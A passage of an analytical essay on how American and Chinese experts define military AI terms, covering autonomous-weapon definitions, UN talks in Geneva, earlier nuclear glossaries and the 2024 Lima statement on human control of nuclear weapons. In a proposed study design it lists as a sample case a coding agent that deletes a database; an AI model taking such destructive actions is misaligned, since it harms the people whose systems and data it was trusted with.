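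A few days earlier, China had submitted a paper defining lethal autonomous weapons by the same five characteristics that it used again in 2022. Kania pointed out that this definition excluded weapons that had a shutdown failsafe or could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. She thought that banning the few weapons that met the definition might implicitly legitimise all the others.

Her best evidence is the Chinese army's own dictionary. The 2011 edition defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, whether or not anyone can stop it. China thus had a broad definition for its officers and a very narrow one for foreign diplomats, as we would expect if the narrow one were a bargaining position. But the dictionary describes equipment, while China's diplomats were proposing what to outlaw, and no government would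 want to outlaw everything its army calls an AI weapon.

China's support for a treaty has been less steady than its definition. In December 2016 it backed a binding protocol to fill what it called a legal gap. The April 2018 paper did not repeat this support, but the delegation called for a ban within days. Kania suggested that the ambiguity let China side with the countries that wanted a ban while staying free to develop the weapons. The ambiguity might also have put pressure on the militaries of democracies, which have to worry more about public opinion.

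In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment said that China's diplomacy on military AI still focused on "rivaling and counterbalancing" American efforts to set standards. He added that China often refused to endorse "responsible" practices because it considered responsibility a politically charged idea with no objective meaning. The article itself made the harsher charge that the narrow definition let China claim to support a ban while exempting "the vast majority" of autonomous systems that a military might want.

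China replies that broad bans could weaken legitimate defences, and in the 2018 paper it also warned against any prejudged outcome that "may impede the development of AI technology". The point about defence is reasonable, since a badly written ban could outlaw the guns that protect ships from missiles. Its objection about technology is weaker, because the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, China's own model for a treaty, left surgeons and armies free to use lasers for other purposes. A ban on a type of weapon can therefore leave the underlying technology alone without requiring the weapon to meet five conditions.

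China may also sincerely support the narrow ban. Kania described the Chinese military as insisting on centralised command and hesitating to trust its own officers with much independence, let alone machines. Its generals probably don't want a weapon that nobody can stop. If so, the ban would still require China to give up almost nothing.

### The American preference for "judgment"

The US government gave its reasons in a 2018 paper for the same expert group. It argued that the right level of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. It also argued that a person can control a weapon while exercising little or no judgment, as when an operator approves each strike by pressing a button by reflex.

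The button example is a good objection to the Chinese glossary's entry on meaningful human control, which arguably allows hasty confirmation. However, the argument from variety doesn't rule out minimum standards. Some of the standards in Directive 3000.09, such as its rule on the time and area of an attack, already apply to very different weapons. The US government evidently thinks some requirements suit nearly all weapons but doesn't want a treaty to impose them.

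The United States has also tried to spread its approach through a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the State Department presented in February 2023. The declaration adapted the Pentagon's policy for other countries. By that November, 45 of them had joined, but China had not. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, told Breaking Defense that because the declaration wasn't binding, it "gives us some wiggle room". Campaigners for a treaty object to the declaration because it isn't binding.

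The United States also gave up wording in the declaration to win support. The first version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. American diplomats removed it after consultations so that it wouldn't deter other countries from signing. This concession had nothing to do with protecting American weapons, because the United States had already made that commitment with Britain and France.

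The broad US definition of an autonomous weapon is consistent with the explanation from interest, even though a government trying to avoid restrictions might be expected to choose a narrower one. The definition only decides which weapons need senior review, so its breadth barely restricts the Pentagon. Most of the weapons that either army might want stay legal under both China's narrow definition, which comes with a ban, and the broad American one, which doesn't.

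### The General Assembly and the UN expert group

In late 2023, Austria proposed a General Assembly resolution that asked the UN secretary-general to collect and report countries' views on autonomous weapons. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained, although China was the only one of the three that said it wanted a ban.

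Catherine Connolly of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that China had disagreed with parts of the resolution on characteristics and definitions. Zhao thought China was reluctant to give the General Assembly a larger role because it preferred the expert group in Geneva, where every state has a veto. The US joined the majority but also had reservations. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted that it had warned against undercutting the Geneva group, which was roughly what Russia said when it voted no. In his view the Americans "played it better" by voting with the majority. The 2026 resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, though that total doesn't show how the US or China voted.

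The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and takes decisions by consensus. In 2023, the members asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair then revised the draft, called the "rolling text", from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

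The group adopted its report in early September 2026. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards possible treaty talks. The report defines autonomous weapons as those that can identify, select and attack a target "without the need to refer the issue to a human being", in the Guardian's wording, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This definition is much closer to the American one than to China's, because it doesn't require the weapon to be impossible to stop or to learn by itself. The loitering munition discussed earlier would count with or without its abort link.

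China, as a member of the convention, accepted a definition far broader than the one in its own proposed ban. It probably did so because the report didn't ban anything, though its position could also be more flexible than critics think. France thought the report could lead to a treaty that bans "completely autonomous" weapons and regulates weapons with some autonomous functions. China's two classes divide weapons in much the same way. If negotiators take up the French idea, they will probably turn to arguing over what "completely" means.

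*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, asks in its subtitle whether the report was "Consensus Without Agreement?" *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, reported that the text no longer included wording on human control. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a good enough basis for negotiations, even though it didn't reflect all the progress that countries had made.

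### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But any single member could block a decision.

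*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed through the last night. The newsletter's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for binding rules. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the main parts of the text and proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for countries to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

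The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument by consensus. Countries will decide later whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it less favorably.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose, while the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Americans still preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. China was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol.

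China gave up nothing by being open that week, because Russia was blocking negotiations. Nobody could therefore find out whether China would accept a protocol covering weapons with only three or four of the five characteristics in China's definition.

### Dong Ting on the competition to define risk

In September 2025, Dong made a similar argument about AI risk in general. She asked why, if AI threatened human survival, the threat didn't unite the scientists and officials who kept agreeing at conferences that AI was dangerous and then went straight back to competing. She answered that defining the risk had become "a new arena for international competition".

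Nuclear weapons have measurable dangers, such as blast and radiation, so governments could identify the danger first and then design rules for it. Nobody can prove which risk from AI is the greatest. Dong thinks that governments and companies therefore work backwards, choosing the kind of governance they want and then defining the problem to suit it. In her view, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics and trustworthiness builds on its experience of regulating data. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong's argument is more convincing because it includes China, which someone who only wanted to defend Beijing would have left out.

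This account is compatible with the cultural one Dong gave at the Brookings webinar. Culture might make a definition seem natural to a country's experts, and interest might then lead its government to promote that definition abroad. But the cause matters for the dialogue. Explaining the background should clear up much of the confusion if the definitions differ because of culture, whereas two sides that chose their definitions for advantage could understand each other perfectly and still refuse to change them.

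Dong still saw room for cooperation. She considered a single global framework unachievable and unnecessary, and wanted countries to try different models of governance and learn from one another. She also advised policymakers to look for the "genuine concerns and legitimate interests" behind other countries' definitions, which is a reason to keep comparing those definitions.

One weakness in her argument is that almost any definition of risk benefits somebody, so knowing who benefits doesn't prove why anyone chose it. Her account of American definitions also doesn't fit the American glossary very well, because the glossary's entries on catastrophic and existential risk don't mention AI, let alone Silicon Valley's models.

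### What the three explanations predict

If national interest drives a definition, the definition should change when interests change, and experts should disagree little about terms that nobody negotiates over. If doctrine drives the definition, it should follow its source text, even where this helps nobody. If the definition comes from tradition, it should stay stable for years, and a country's officials, officers and scholars should share it.

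| Term | Best explanation | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human-machine interaction; decision point | Doctrine and source texts | Very little |
| Autonomous weapon, Chinese entry | Interest, through a diplomatic paper that the experts copied | China accepted a broader UN definition in 2026 |
| Autonomous weapon, US entry | Doctrine | The definition also suits the Pentagon, because it leads only to a review |
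| Meaningful human control, Chinese entry | Security culture, but weakly | The government's own test is whether people can stop the weapon |
| Loss of control, Chinese entry | Source texts for weapons knowledge; unclear for the rest | Two US senators proposed a similar definition |
| Catastrophic and existential risk, US entries | An old source text on nuclear planning | The experts adapted the figures to a new purpose |

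National interest is the hardest of the three explanations to test. A narrow ban suits China if its army is behind, because the army gains time to catch up, but it suits China equally well if its army is ahead. Tradition could explain why the five characteristics stayed the same from 2018 to 2022, but so could interest, since China's interest may not have changed either. The army's broader dictionary definition is better evidence against tradition, because a definition rooted in a shared tradition shouldn't depend so much on the audience.

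National interest should also matter less to the glossary teams than to diplomats, since experts in an unofficial dialogue can't commit anyone to a ban. Magnier's *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* quotes Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who had taken part in unofficial US-Chinese talks on AI. She found both sides keen to define autonomous weapons, and thought both saw what AI might set off as a common threat.

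The Chinese entry on meaningful human control supports this view because it calls for human confirmation before a strike, which the government's proposed ban doesn't require. A team that only wanted to protect its government's freedom to build weapons wouldn't have included that. The centralised command culture that Kania described would explain the entry better, because commanders who don't trust their subordinates to act alone would want to approve a machine's attacks. But Kania also thought the Chinese military was fairly comfortable with people only supervising a weapon, so culture explains the entry only in part.

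The broad definition of loss of control is harder to connect with a national interest, because it would cover more incidents in both the US and China.

The next two years should test this explanation better. If the expert group drafts real prohibitions, China will have to decide whether to keep demanding that a banned weapon have all five characteristics. If China drops this demand only in return for limits on American weapons, that would be good evidence that the definition was a bargaining position. The Pentagon is also due to revise its directive. If the American experts copy any new definition in it, they will be following doctrine, even if the Pentagon changed the wording out of national interest.

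## Whether comparing definitions reduces misperception

Comparing definitions can correct mistaken beliefs about what the other side means by its words, but it does much less to correct mistaken beliefs about what the other side's weapons can do or what its government intends. People who take part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue think it has reduced misperception, and they may well be right, but nobody has published a measurement. In older talks, which offer a longer record, American and Chinese nuclear experts took years to understand each other's basic terms, and their governments then did little with what the experts had learned.

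### Meaning, capabilities and intentions

The political scientist Robert Jervis did much to make misperception a subject of study, mainly through his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his 1988 article "War and Misperception", he used the word broadly to include wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react.

Jervis was most interested in intentions. His spiral model describes the kind of arms race that Chris Meserole feared, in which frightened states mistake each other's defensive build-ups for preparations to attack. He contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which the rival is aggressive and the mistake is thinking it harmless. Correcting a misperception doesn't always make people more trusting, because they may have been underestimating the danger.

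When assessing the glossaries, it helps to distinguish misperceptions about meaning, capabilities and intentions. An American who thinks that all of China's "intelligent weapons" choose their own targets is wrong about meaning. A Chinese planner who thinks an American drone can reliably tell a tank from a tractor, when it can't, is wrong about capabilities. If the drone then destroys a Chinese tractor by mistake and the planner concludes that Washington ordered the strike, the planner is wrong about intentions.

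A glossary deals directly only with meaning. Jervis's earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), helps explain this limit by distinguishing signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, works because both sides know the conventions, but a dishonest government can send the same signal as an honest one. An index is evidence that is hard to fake. A glossary helps each side understand the other's signals, but it doesn't make those signals harder to fake. If China promises to keep its weapons under human control, an American can look up what Chinese experts mean by "control", but the entry contains no evidence that the army will keep the promise.

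Still, misunderstanding a word can make people misjudge the speaker's intentions. In *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, Santoro and Gromoll (2020) recalled that Chinese experts looked alarmed when Americans said they wanted to "strengthen deterrence". To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, or using threats to make a country act against its will. They also wondered whether "strategic stability" meant preserving the status quo and holding back China's rise. Explaining the terms could remove the alarm that came from the wording, but it couldn't settle whether American forces threatened China.

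### How the talks might correct mistakes

The two teams can discuss terminology when politics blocks most other subjects. Dong Ting recalled at the January 2025 Brookings webinar that substantive US-China dialogue had become increasingly difficult, while work on terms created "conceptual meeting points". She added that different definitions sometimes turned out to express a shared concern. This helps explain why the talks survived, but people can meet for years and keep the same mistaken beliefs. Terms can also be a sensitive subject. In the early nuclear talks, Chinese participants didn't want to discuss deterrence or strategic stability because they associated both with the Cold War.

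Writing definitions down also makes differences easier to notice. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a different series of unofficial talks around 2020. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides "were talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until they "both really put things down in print". For example, where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform". People who didn't attend the talks can also learn about such differences from a published glossary.

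Meserole most valued the Brookings and Tsinghua teams' early memos on how AI systems fail, which went beyond definitions. The memos were better evidence of competence than a glossary entry would have been, because anyone can copy a definition of reliability, but it's hard to write well about how image recognition fails in fog without understanding it. However, they could only show that a group of experts knew the dangers, not that the officers and engineers who buy and build weapons act on that knowledge.

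Scenarios come closest to testing beliefs about intentions, because players have to decide what an event means and how to respond. Jacquelyn Schneider's first scenario included AI and nuclear weapons. She had wondered whether the teams were ready for that and found that they were. Later scenarios covered disinformation and accidents involving conventional weapons. She said the games also showed where the two sides disagreed or "misperceive each other", but gave no examples. Lu Chuanying, a player, remembered almost everyone insisting on a human in the loop because nobody wanted events to get out of control.

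The most specific example comes from the talks that Shanahan attended. In one exercise, with invented countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The country that owns the weapon blames the algorithm. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that participants quickly realised "nobody's going to believe either side" in such a case.

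Anyone who had expected an honest explanation to work would have learned they were wrong about how the other side would react. But a shared definition of "accident" wouldn't have helped, because the pilot's government would have understood the explanation and still thought it was a lie. The participants then discussed standards for testing weapons and investigating incidents, which could at least produce evidence harder to fake.

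### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this evidence is testimony from people who gave their time to the talks and want them to continue. It may still be accurate, since Meserole's account of the memos is specific and people from both countries tell similar stories. Xiao Qian said that the dialogue had met its original objectives, but she was referring to understanding and trust "among our experts", a group of a few dozen people, and she admitted that political tension had limited progress.

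The organisers have also claimed more than they have shown. In April 2024, Brookings wrote that the dialogue had proved that American and Chinese experts could "narrow differences and puncture myths". It listed several points both sides agreed on, such as human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but didn't name a myth that anyone had stopped believing. The experts may have agreed on some of those points before they met.

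A change in their beliefs could also have other causes. AI went from a specialist subject to front-page news between 2019 and 2025, so experts who never attended a round would have learned a good deal about the other country from published work. People who already think the other side is reasonable are also more likely to accept an invitation.

Researchers have had trouble measuring the effects of unofficial talks elsewhere too. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of such talks in the Middle East and South Asia, distinguished between changing participants' minds, spreading ideas at home and influencing governments. She found effects on participants easier to identify than effects on policy.

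Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage (2005) found that a year after a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, participants felt more empathy for the other ethnic group than similar people who had not attended. This is encouraging, but someone can empathise with a rival and still misjudge what it will do.

A better study of the AI dialogue wouldn't be hard to design. Before a round, each expert could privately read 20 short cases, such as a munition with no abort link or a coding agent that deletes a database. The experts would say whether each case fits their understanding of a term, then predict the other team's answers. Comparing the predictions with the actual answers would give each expert a score for how well they know what the other team means by the term. Asking them to predict how the other team would react to an incident could test beliefs about something closer to its intentions.

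The organisers could then draw lots to decide who attends. Xiao mentioned a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom can come every time, so some would stay at home anyway. Half of those at home could read the glossaries while the other half did not, and everyone would take the test again six months later. If the readers improved as much as those who attended, the glossaries would account for much of the improvement. If only those who attended improved, the meetings were probably the cause.

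A study of about 50 people would detect only a large effect. A bigger study could give the glossaries to several hundred officers at military staff colleges, who would matter more in a crisis than retired officials. Beliefs about capabilities would still be very hard to test, because outsiders don't know the right answers.

### Earlier nuclear and cyber glossaries

American and Chinese scientists had been discussing nuclear arms control for almost 20 years when they decided, in 2006, that they needed a glossary. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* appeared in 2008 with about 1,000 terms. Most needed only a translation. When a term had one meaning in one language but several possible meanings in the other, the scientists wrote a common definition. When usage varied even within one language, they listed the different meanings, such as those used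 in military or diplomatic circles. According to the preface, if the two sides couldn't agree, they should at least understand each other's usage. The AI teams are now trying to do roughly the same.

The Chinese authors included Hu Side and other scientists from the institutes that design China's nuclear weapons, but there is little public evidence of who used the glossary. The Beijing publisher printed 2,000 copies, and the scientists also put it online. The National Academies credit it with leading to an official glossary by the five recognised nuclear powers, which is plausible because China led the official project and the same Beijing publisher issued both books. The National Academies also mention later reviews of the first glossary's impact but do not report what they found.

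The five powers often called the P5 (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) set up a working group in 2011, which met three times in Beijing. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) defined 227 terms in four languages. After four more meetings, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) added 60. Both editions, which have no legal status, were meant to increase understanding among the five and make discussions with other countries easier.

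Most of the 2015 edition deals with technical subjects such as nuclear materials, inspections and reactors. Its section on strategic policy defines only one term, "nuclear parity", and the same section in 2022 defines three. Neither section covers deterrence or strategic stability, the terms that had caused American and Chinese experts so much trouble. The group probably left them out because it worked by consensus. The AI teams could include strategic stability because each side wrote its own definition without needing the other's approval. A joint glossary is more useful to negotiators where it exists, but parallel glossaries can cover terms the two sides disagree about.

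Even the term "nuclear parity" needed a definition. Roberts (2020) reported in *Taking Stock* that Chinese experts cited their army's official dictionary, which defines parity as mutual vulnerability. On that definition, a country with a few hundred warheads could have parity with one that has thousands. The P5 definition instead requires the two forces to seem roughly equal in quantity, quality and effectiveness.

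This makes it easier to understand a Chinese official who says that China doesn't seek parity, an assurance Chinese experts had given the Americans in unofficial talks. But by the Pentagon's estimates, China's stockpile of warheads then grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. That is still far below the American total, so the assurance may have been true, but knowing exactly what it meant would not have helped anyone foresee the build-up.

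The five powers presented the two editions to the 2015 and 2022 conferences reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both conferences ended without an agreed final document, because of disputes that did not come from misunderstood terms. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied.

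The cyber glossary was a joint project of the EastWest Institute, an American think tank that has since closed, and the Information Security Institute at Moscow State University. American and Russian experts agreed on 20 terms in 2011 and added 20 more in 2014. They faced a problem like the one with *anquan*. Russian officials preferred the term "information security", which can include the content people read, and Americans suspected it would be used to justify censorship. The experts concentrated on "cyber" terms and left the wider dispute unresolved.

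In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on a direct line for cyber crises and ways to exchange warnings about incidents. The glossary may have made these talks easier, but it's hard to show that it did, and neither government appears to have adopted its definitions. Washington suspended the related working group after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The glossary's forty agreed definitions did not prevent Russian military intelligence from hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, during the American election campaign.

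| Glossary | Number of terms | Status | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese academies, nuclear security (2008) | About 1,000, most of them only translated | Joint, unofficial | The P5 glossary, according to the National Academies |
| EastWest Institute and Moscow State University, cyber (2011 and 2014) | 20, then 20 more | Joint, unofficial | Official crisis measures in 2013, but no proven link |
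| Five nuclear powers (2015 and 2022) | 227, then 60 more | Joint, official, not binding | Two review conferences that failed for other reasons |

### What the US-China nuclear talks achieved

American and Chinese experts met 22 times between 2004 and 2019 to discuss nuclear policy, with half the meetings in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Serving officials and officers also attended in a private capacity. A US Defense Department agency spent about $5 million on the meetings. Roberts, who attended most of them, said participants used the first phase to explain policies and build a common vocabulary.

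Santoro and Gromoll estimated that it took four to five years to reach a common understanding of the basic concepts. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro (2022) wrote that the experts had stopped debating issues for a time to define terms, because they saw no point in a debate without a common language. According to Santoro, this greatly improved the discussions, but the experts still disagreed about some terms and never defined others. Governments used "strategic stability" widely, for example, but no official document defined it, even in the United States. American experts usually meant preventing nuclear crises and arms races by it, while Chinese experts could mean almost the whole of foreign policy.

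By 2017 the gap had narrowed, at least among specialists. According to Pacific Forum's *In Search of Organizing Principle* (2017), Chinese participants said that China's strategic specialists understood the term, evidently "strategic stability", much as Americans did. The participants also saw the term as a sign that Washington wanted a constructive relationship, and warned that dropping it from the next US nuclear policy review would raise questions about US intentions. The Trump administration soon stopped using it. Learning the term had given the Chinese another way to judge US intentions, and their judgment may have been correct.

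The talks also changed some American beliefs about Chinese intentions. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, wrote in Roberts's collection that after several rounds, the Americans stopped questioning whether China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first was authentic. They still doubted that China would stick to it in extreme circumstances. Roberts saw evidence that the policy was authentic in the small size of China's force, which would have made attacking a major nuclear power first very risky. In Jervis's terms, the policy was a signal and the size of the force was an index.

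Experts identified a mistake in how the US reassured China about American missile defence, but Roberts found that Washington had not changed its approach. US officials kept assuring China that the defences were not intended to stop the large-scale strikes that China could launch. Chinese experts explained that China planned no large-scale strikes and intended to retaliate with the few missiles that survived an attack. Even a limited defence might stop those, so the assurance did not address China's concern.

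He wrote that by 2009 the participants had built up a "substantial catalogue of misperceptions" but found that leaders seemed uninterested in dealing with them. The Americans suspected that Chinese leaders preferred to have something to complain about. The Chinese were equally disappointed that the United States didn't change its nuclear policy in response to their concerns. Later, the Communist Party rejected its own experts' apparently unanimous advice to accept official talks. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

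Santoro and Gromoll called the result a "mixed success". The two sides understood each other much better than at the start, but they hadn't brought about official talks or agreed on how to make the relationship more stable. Santoro and Gromoll also thought that mutual understanding and optimism had declined since the early 2010s as the wider relationship got worse. Roberts listed similar failures but judged that the talks had exceeded expectations. A 2014 review by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had helped to convene some of the meetings, found such talks worth continuing. These are informed opinions, but they come from participants and organisers, and none is based on a test of what anyone believed before and after the talks.

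In a 2011 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin made a larger claim, that US-Chinese exchanges on nuclear issues had been important during the test-ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996. But he counted official talks as well as unofficial ones, so it isn't clear how much credit the experts deserve.

### Doubts about the dialogue

Only the few people the organisers choose learn anything directly from the AI dialogue. A retired general's better understanding of China is not much use if the officer on duty never hears what the general learned. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommended including more scientists and technical experts in unofficial talks so that someone identifies the technical problems.

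Understanding can also disappear when people leave. Roberts noted that the nuclear talks became repetitive partly because newcomers needed to catch up. A published glossary has an advantage because newcomers can read it before they arrive. People can also carry what they learn into government. Roberts was a senior Pentagon official for nuclear policy from 2009 to 2013, and he counted helping new officials learn the subject quickly among the talks' achievements.

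Chinese experts spoke more openly as their nuclear meetings with Americans went on. Some sceptics doubt that these experts can say anything their government hasn't approved, which would mean the Americans learn only what Beijing wants them to hear. Santoro and Gromoll did remember stilted talking points at the early meetings, but after three to five years the Chinese were more willing to say which subjects Beijing was reviewing or debating. From the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with each other in front of the Americans. Roberts recalled that an internal Chinese debate about whether to keep the no-first-use policy "erupted in front of us" in 2008. Small groups and tabletop exercises also made people speak more freely.

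The AI dialogue has lasted long enough to reach a similar stage, and its Chinese participants already disagree in public about artificial general intelligence. They may still be much more guarded about their army's weapons.

Another complaint is that China gains more because American policy is so open. Santoro and Gromoll conceded that the Americans gave more information than they received, but said that most of what the Americans shared was already public, while the Chinese information was rare. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind because "we actually want to impart information."

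Clearer terms can also reveal a real conflict. The nuclear experts came to understand each other very well on mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each country can devastate the other. Senior Americans acknowledged that it was an "objective fact", but explained that no president could accept it publicly in front of Congress and allies such as Japan. The Chinese kept asking for a pledge anyway. On another occasion, the Americans said they were worried about China's practice of keeping nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places. According to Roberts, the Chinese replied that the Americans' worry made them more confident that the practice was right.

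Diplomats sometimes choose vague words because defining them could prevent an agreement. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States said that it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and the two governments have interpreted that verb differently for more than half a century. If they had insisted on defining it, they might not have issued a communiqué. They could likewise fail to agree on any statement about human control if they had to define the term first.

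Vague wording is safer in a communiqué than in a rule for weapons. If a rule doesn't make clear whether a drone must wait for a person to confirm its target, two commanders may expect different things and discover the difference only in a crisis.

Qi Haotian accepts much of the sceptics' case. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, he wrote that recognising common risks isn't enough to end the cycle in which suspicion drives each side's actions. He thinks the rivalry is worse than a simple security dilemma, the situation that Jervis's spiral model describes, because each country hopes to use AI to change the balance in its favour, not only to protect what it has. If he is right, some of the suspicion is justified, and a better glossary won't remove it. Qi still wants more unofficial talks, which is reasonable, because even countries with opposed aims would both lose from a war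 that started with a software fault.

Dong pointed out in the same collection that when trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear. A glossary can reduce the number of unclear statements, but it doesn't change what people assume about the rest.

Unofficial talks can even become an excuse for avoiding official ones. After Americans repeatedly requested official nuclear talks, Chinese participants began to argue that the unofficial talks were going so well that official ones were unnecessary. Some also blamed the Obama administration for never defining "strategic stability" precisely, although Chinese officials could have asked for a definition at a first meeting. Santoro argued that unofficial talks should be neither "sideshows to, nor substitutes for," official ones, but should work towards official talks and then support them. The AI experts have had a better chance to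 do this than the nuclear experts did, because the two governments began official talks on AI while the unofficial dialogue was still running.

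## What has carried over into talks between the governments

The best evidence that the unofficial dialogue influenced either government is one sentence about nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. About seven months earlier, Brookings had reported that the experts had reached much the same understanding. There is less evidence that the glossaries had an influence. When official talks on AI resumed in 2026, economic officials led them and mostly discussed advanced AI models rather than weapons.

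### The Lima statement

In Lima, Biden and Xi endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The second phrase is slightly surprising, because Tong Zhao had said a year earlier that China often refused to endorse "responsible" practices, but the wording comes from the American text.

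China's official summary also included the nuclear point, according to a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from the American side. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the rest of the American summary largely repeated the one from the previous year's summit. The Chinese summary was more unusual in style, using "I" when giving Xi's thoughts on the future of the relationship, as if officials had copied parts of his speech.

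In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before. But the United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France. WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that the new part was China's agreement. Anyone who credits the dialogue with the statement therefore has to explain how the dialogue influenced Beijing.

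### Whether the dialogue led to the statement

The order of events is compatible with some influence:

- **November 2023:** Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI.
- **February 2024:** the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discuss their first six terms.
- **April 2024:** Brookings reports the experts' common understanding on nuclear weapons.
- **May 2024:** officials meet in Geneva.
- **August 2024:** the two teams publish their glossaries.
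- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi make the Lima statement.

The experts reached their understanding before the glossaries were published, so the glossaries can't have led to it. By April, the teams had discussed six terms, none of them about human control or nuclear weapons.

There is a better case that the dialogue as a whole influenced the government talks. In its April statement, Brookings reported agreement that humans, not AI-enabled systems, must keep control over "the final decision to use nuclear weapons", which is close to the wording in Lima. It also wrote that the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Some of the Chinese experts held posts at a military university, so they could have told people in the armed forces that the wording was harmless.

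There are several other explanations, though. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter aisafetychina credited the official talks in Geneva. The Lowy analysis linked the sentence to concern about Russia's nuclear threats, which had nothing to do with the experts. The United States had also long wanted other countries to make this commitment. And China probably gave up very little by making the statement, since an army that insists on centralised command is unlikely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

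These explanations could all be true. The experts may have tested the wording before officials negotiated it, and the leaders may then have approved it because it required little of them. But no public document appears to trace the sentence to the dialogue, and the governments could easily have reached it without the experts' help. A Chinese official's account of how Beijing decided to agree would be much better evidence than the timing.

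### What the Lima statement doesn't define

The American readout defines neither "human control" nor "decision." Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president with six minutes to respond orders a launch. A human made the decision, but only because of the false report.

Neither team wrote its entry on meaningful human control with nuclear weapons in mind, but the two entries suggest how experts might disagree about this case. The American entry requires an informed decision, so an American expert could argue that the president lacked control. The Chinese entry requires human confirmation, which the president gave, but it also rules out relying only on sensors. A Chinese expert might therefore ask whether anyone had checked the warning by other means.

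In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, and it is a political statement that neither country can verify.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS wanted to fill some of these gaps. According to the aisafetychina newsletter's summary of his May 2026 proposals, he thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. He suggested that the two countries agree on red lines and detailed ways to assess the risks, and bring in Britain, France and Russia. Russia would matter most, since Britain and France had already made the basic commitment.

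### From Busan to Washington

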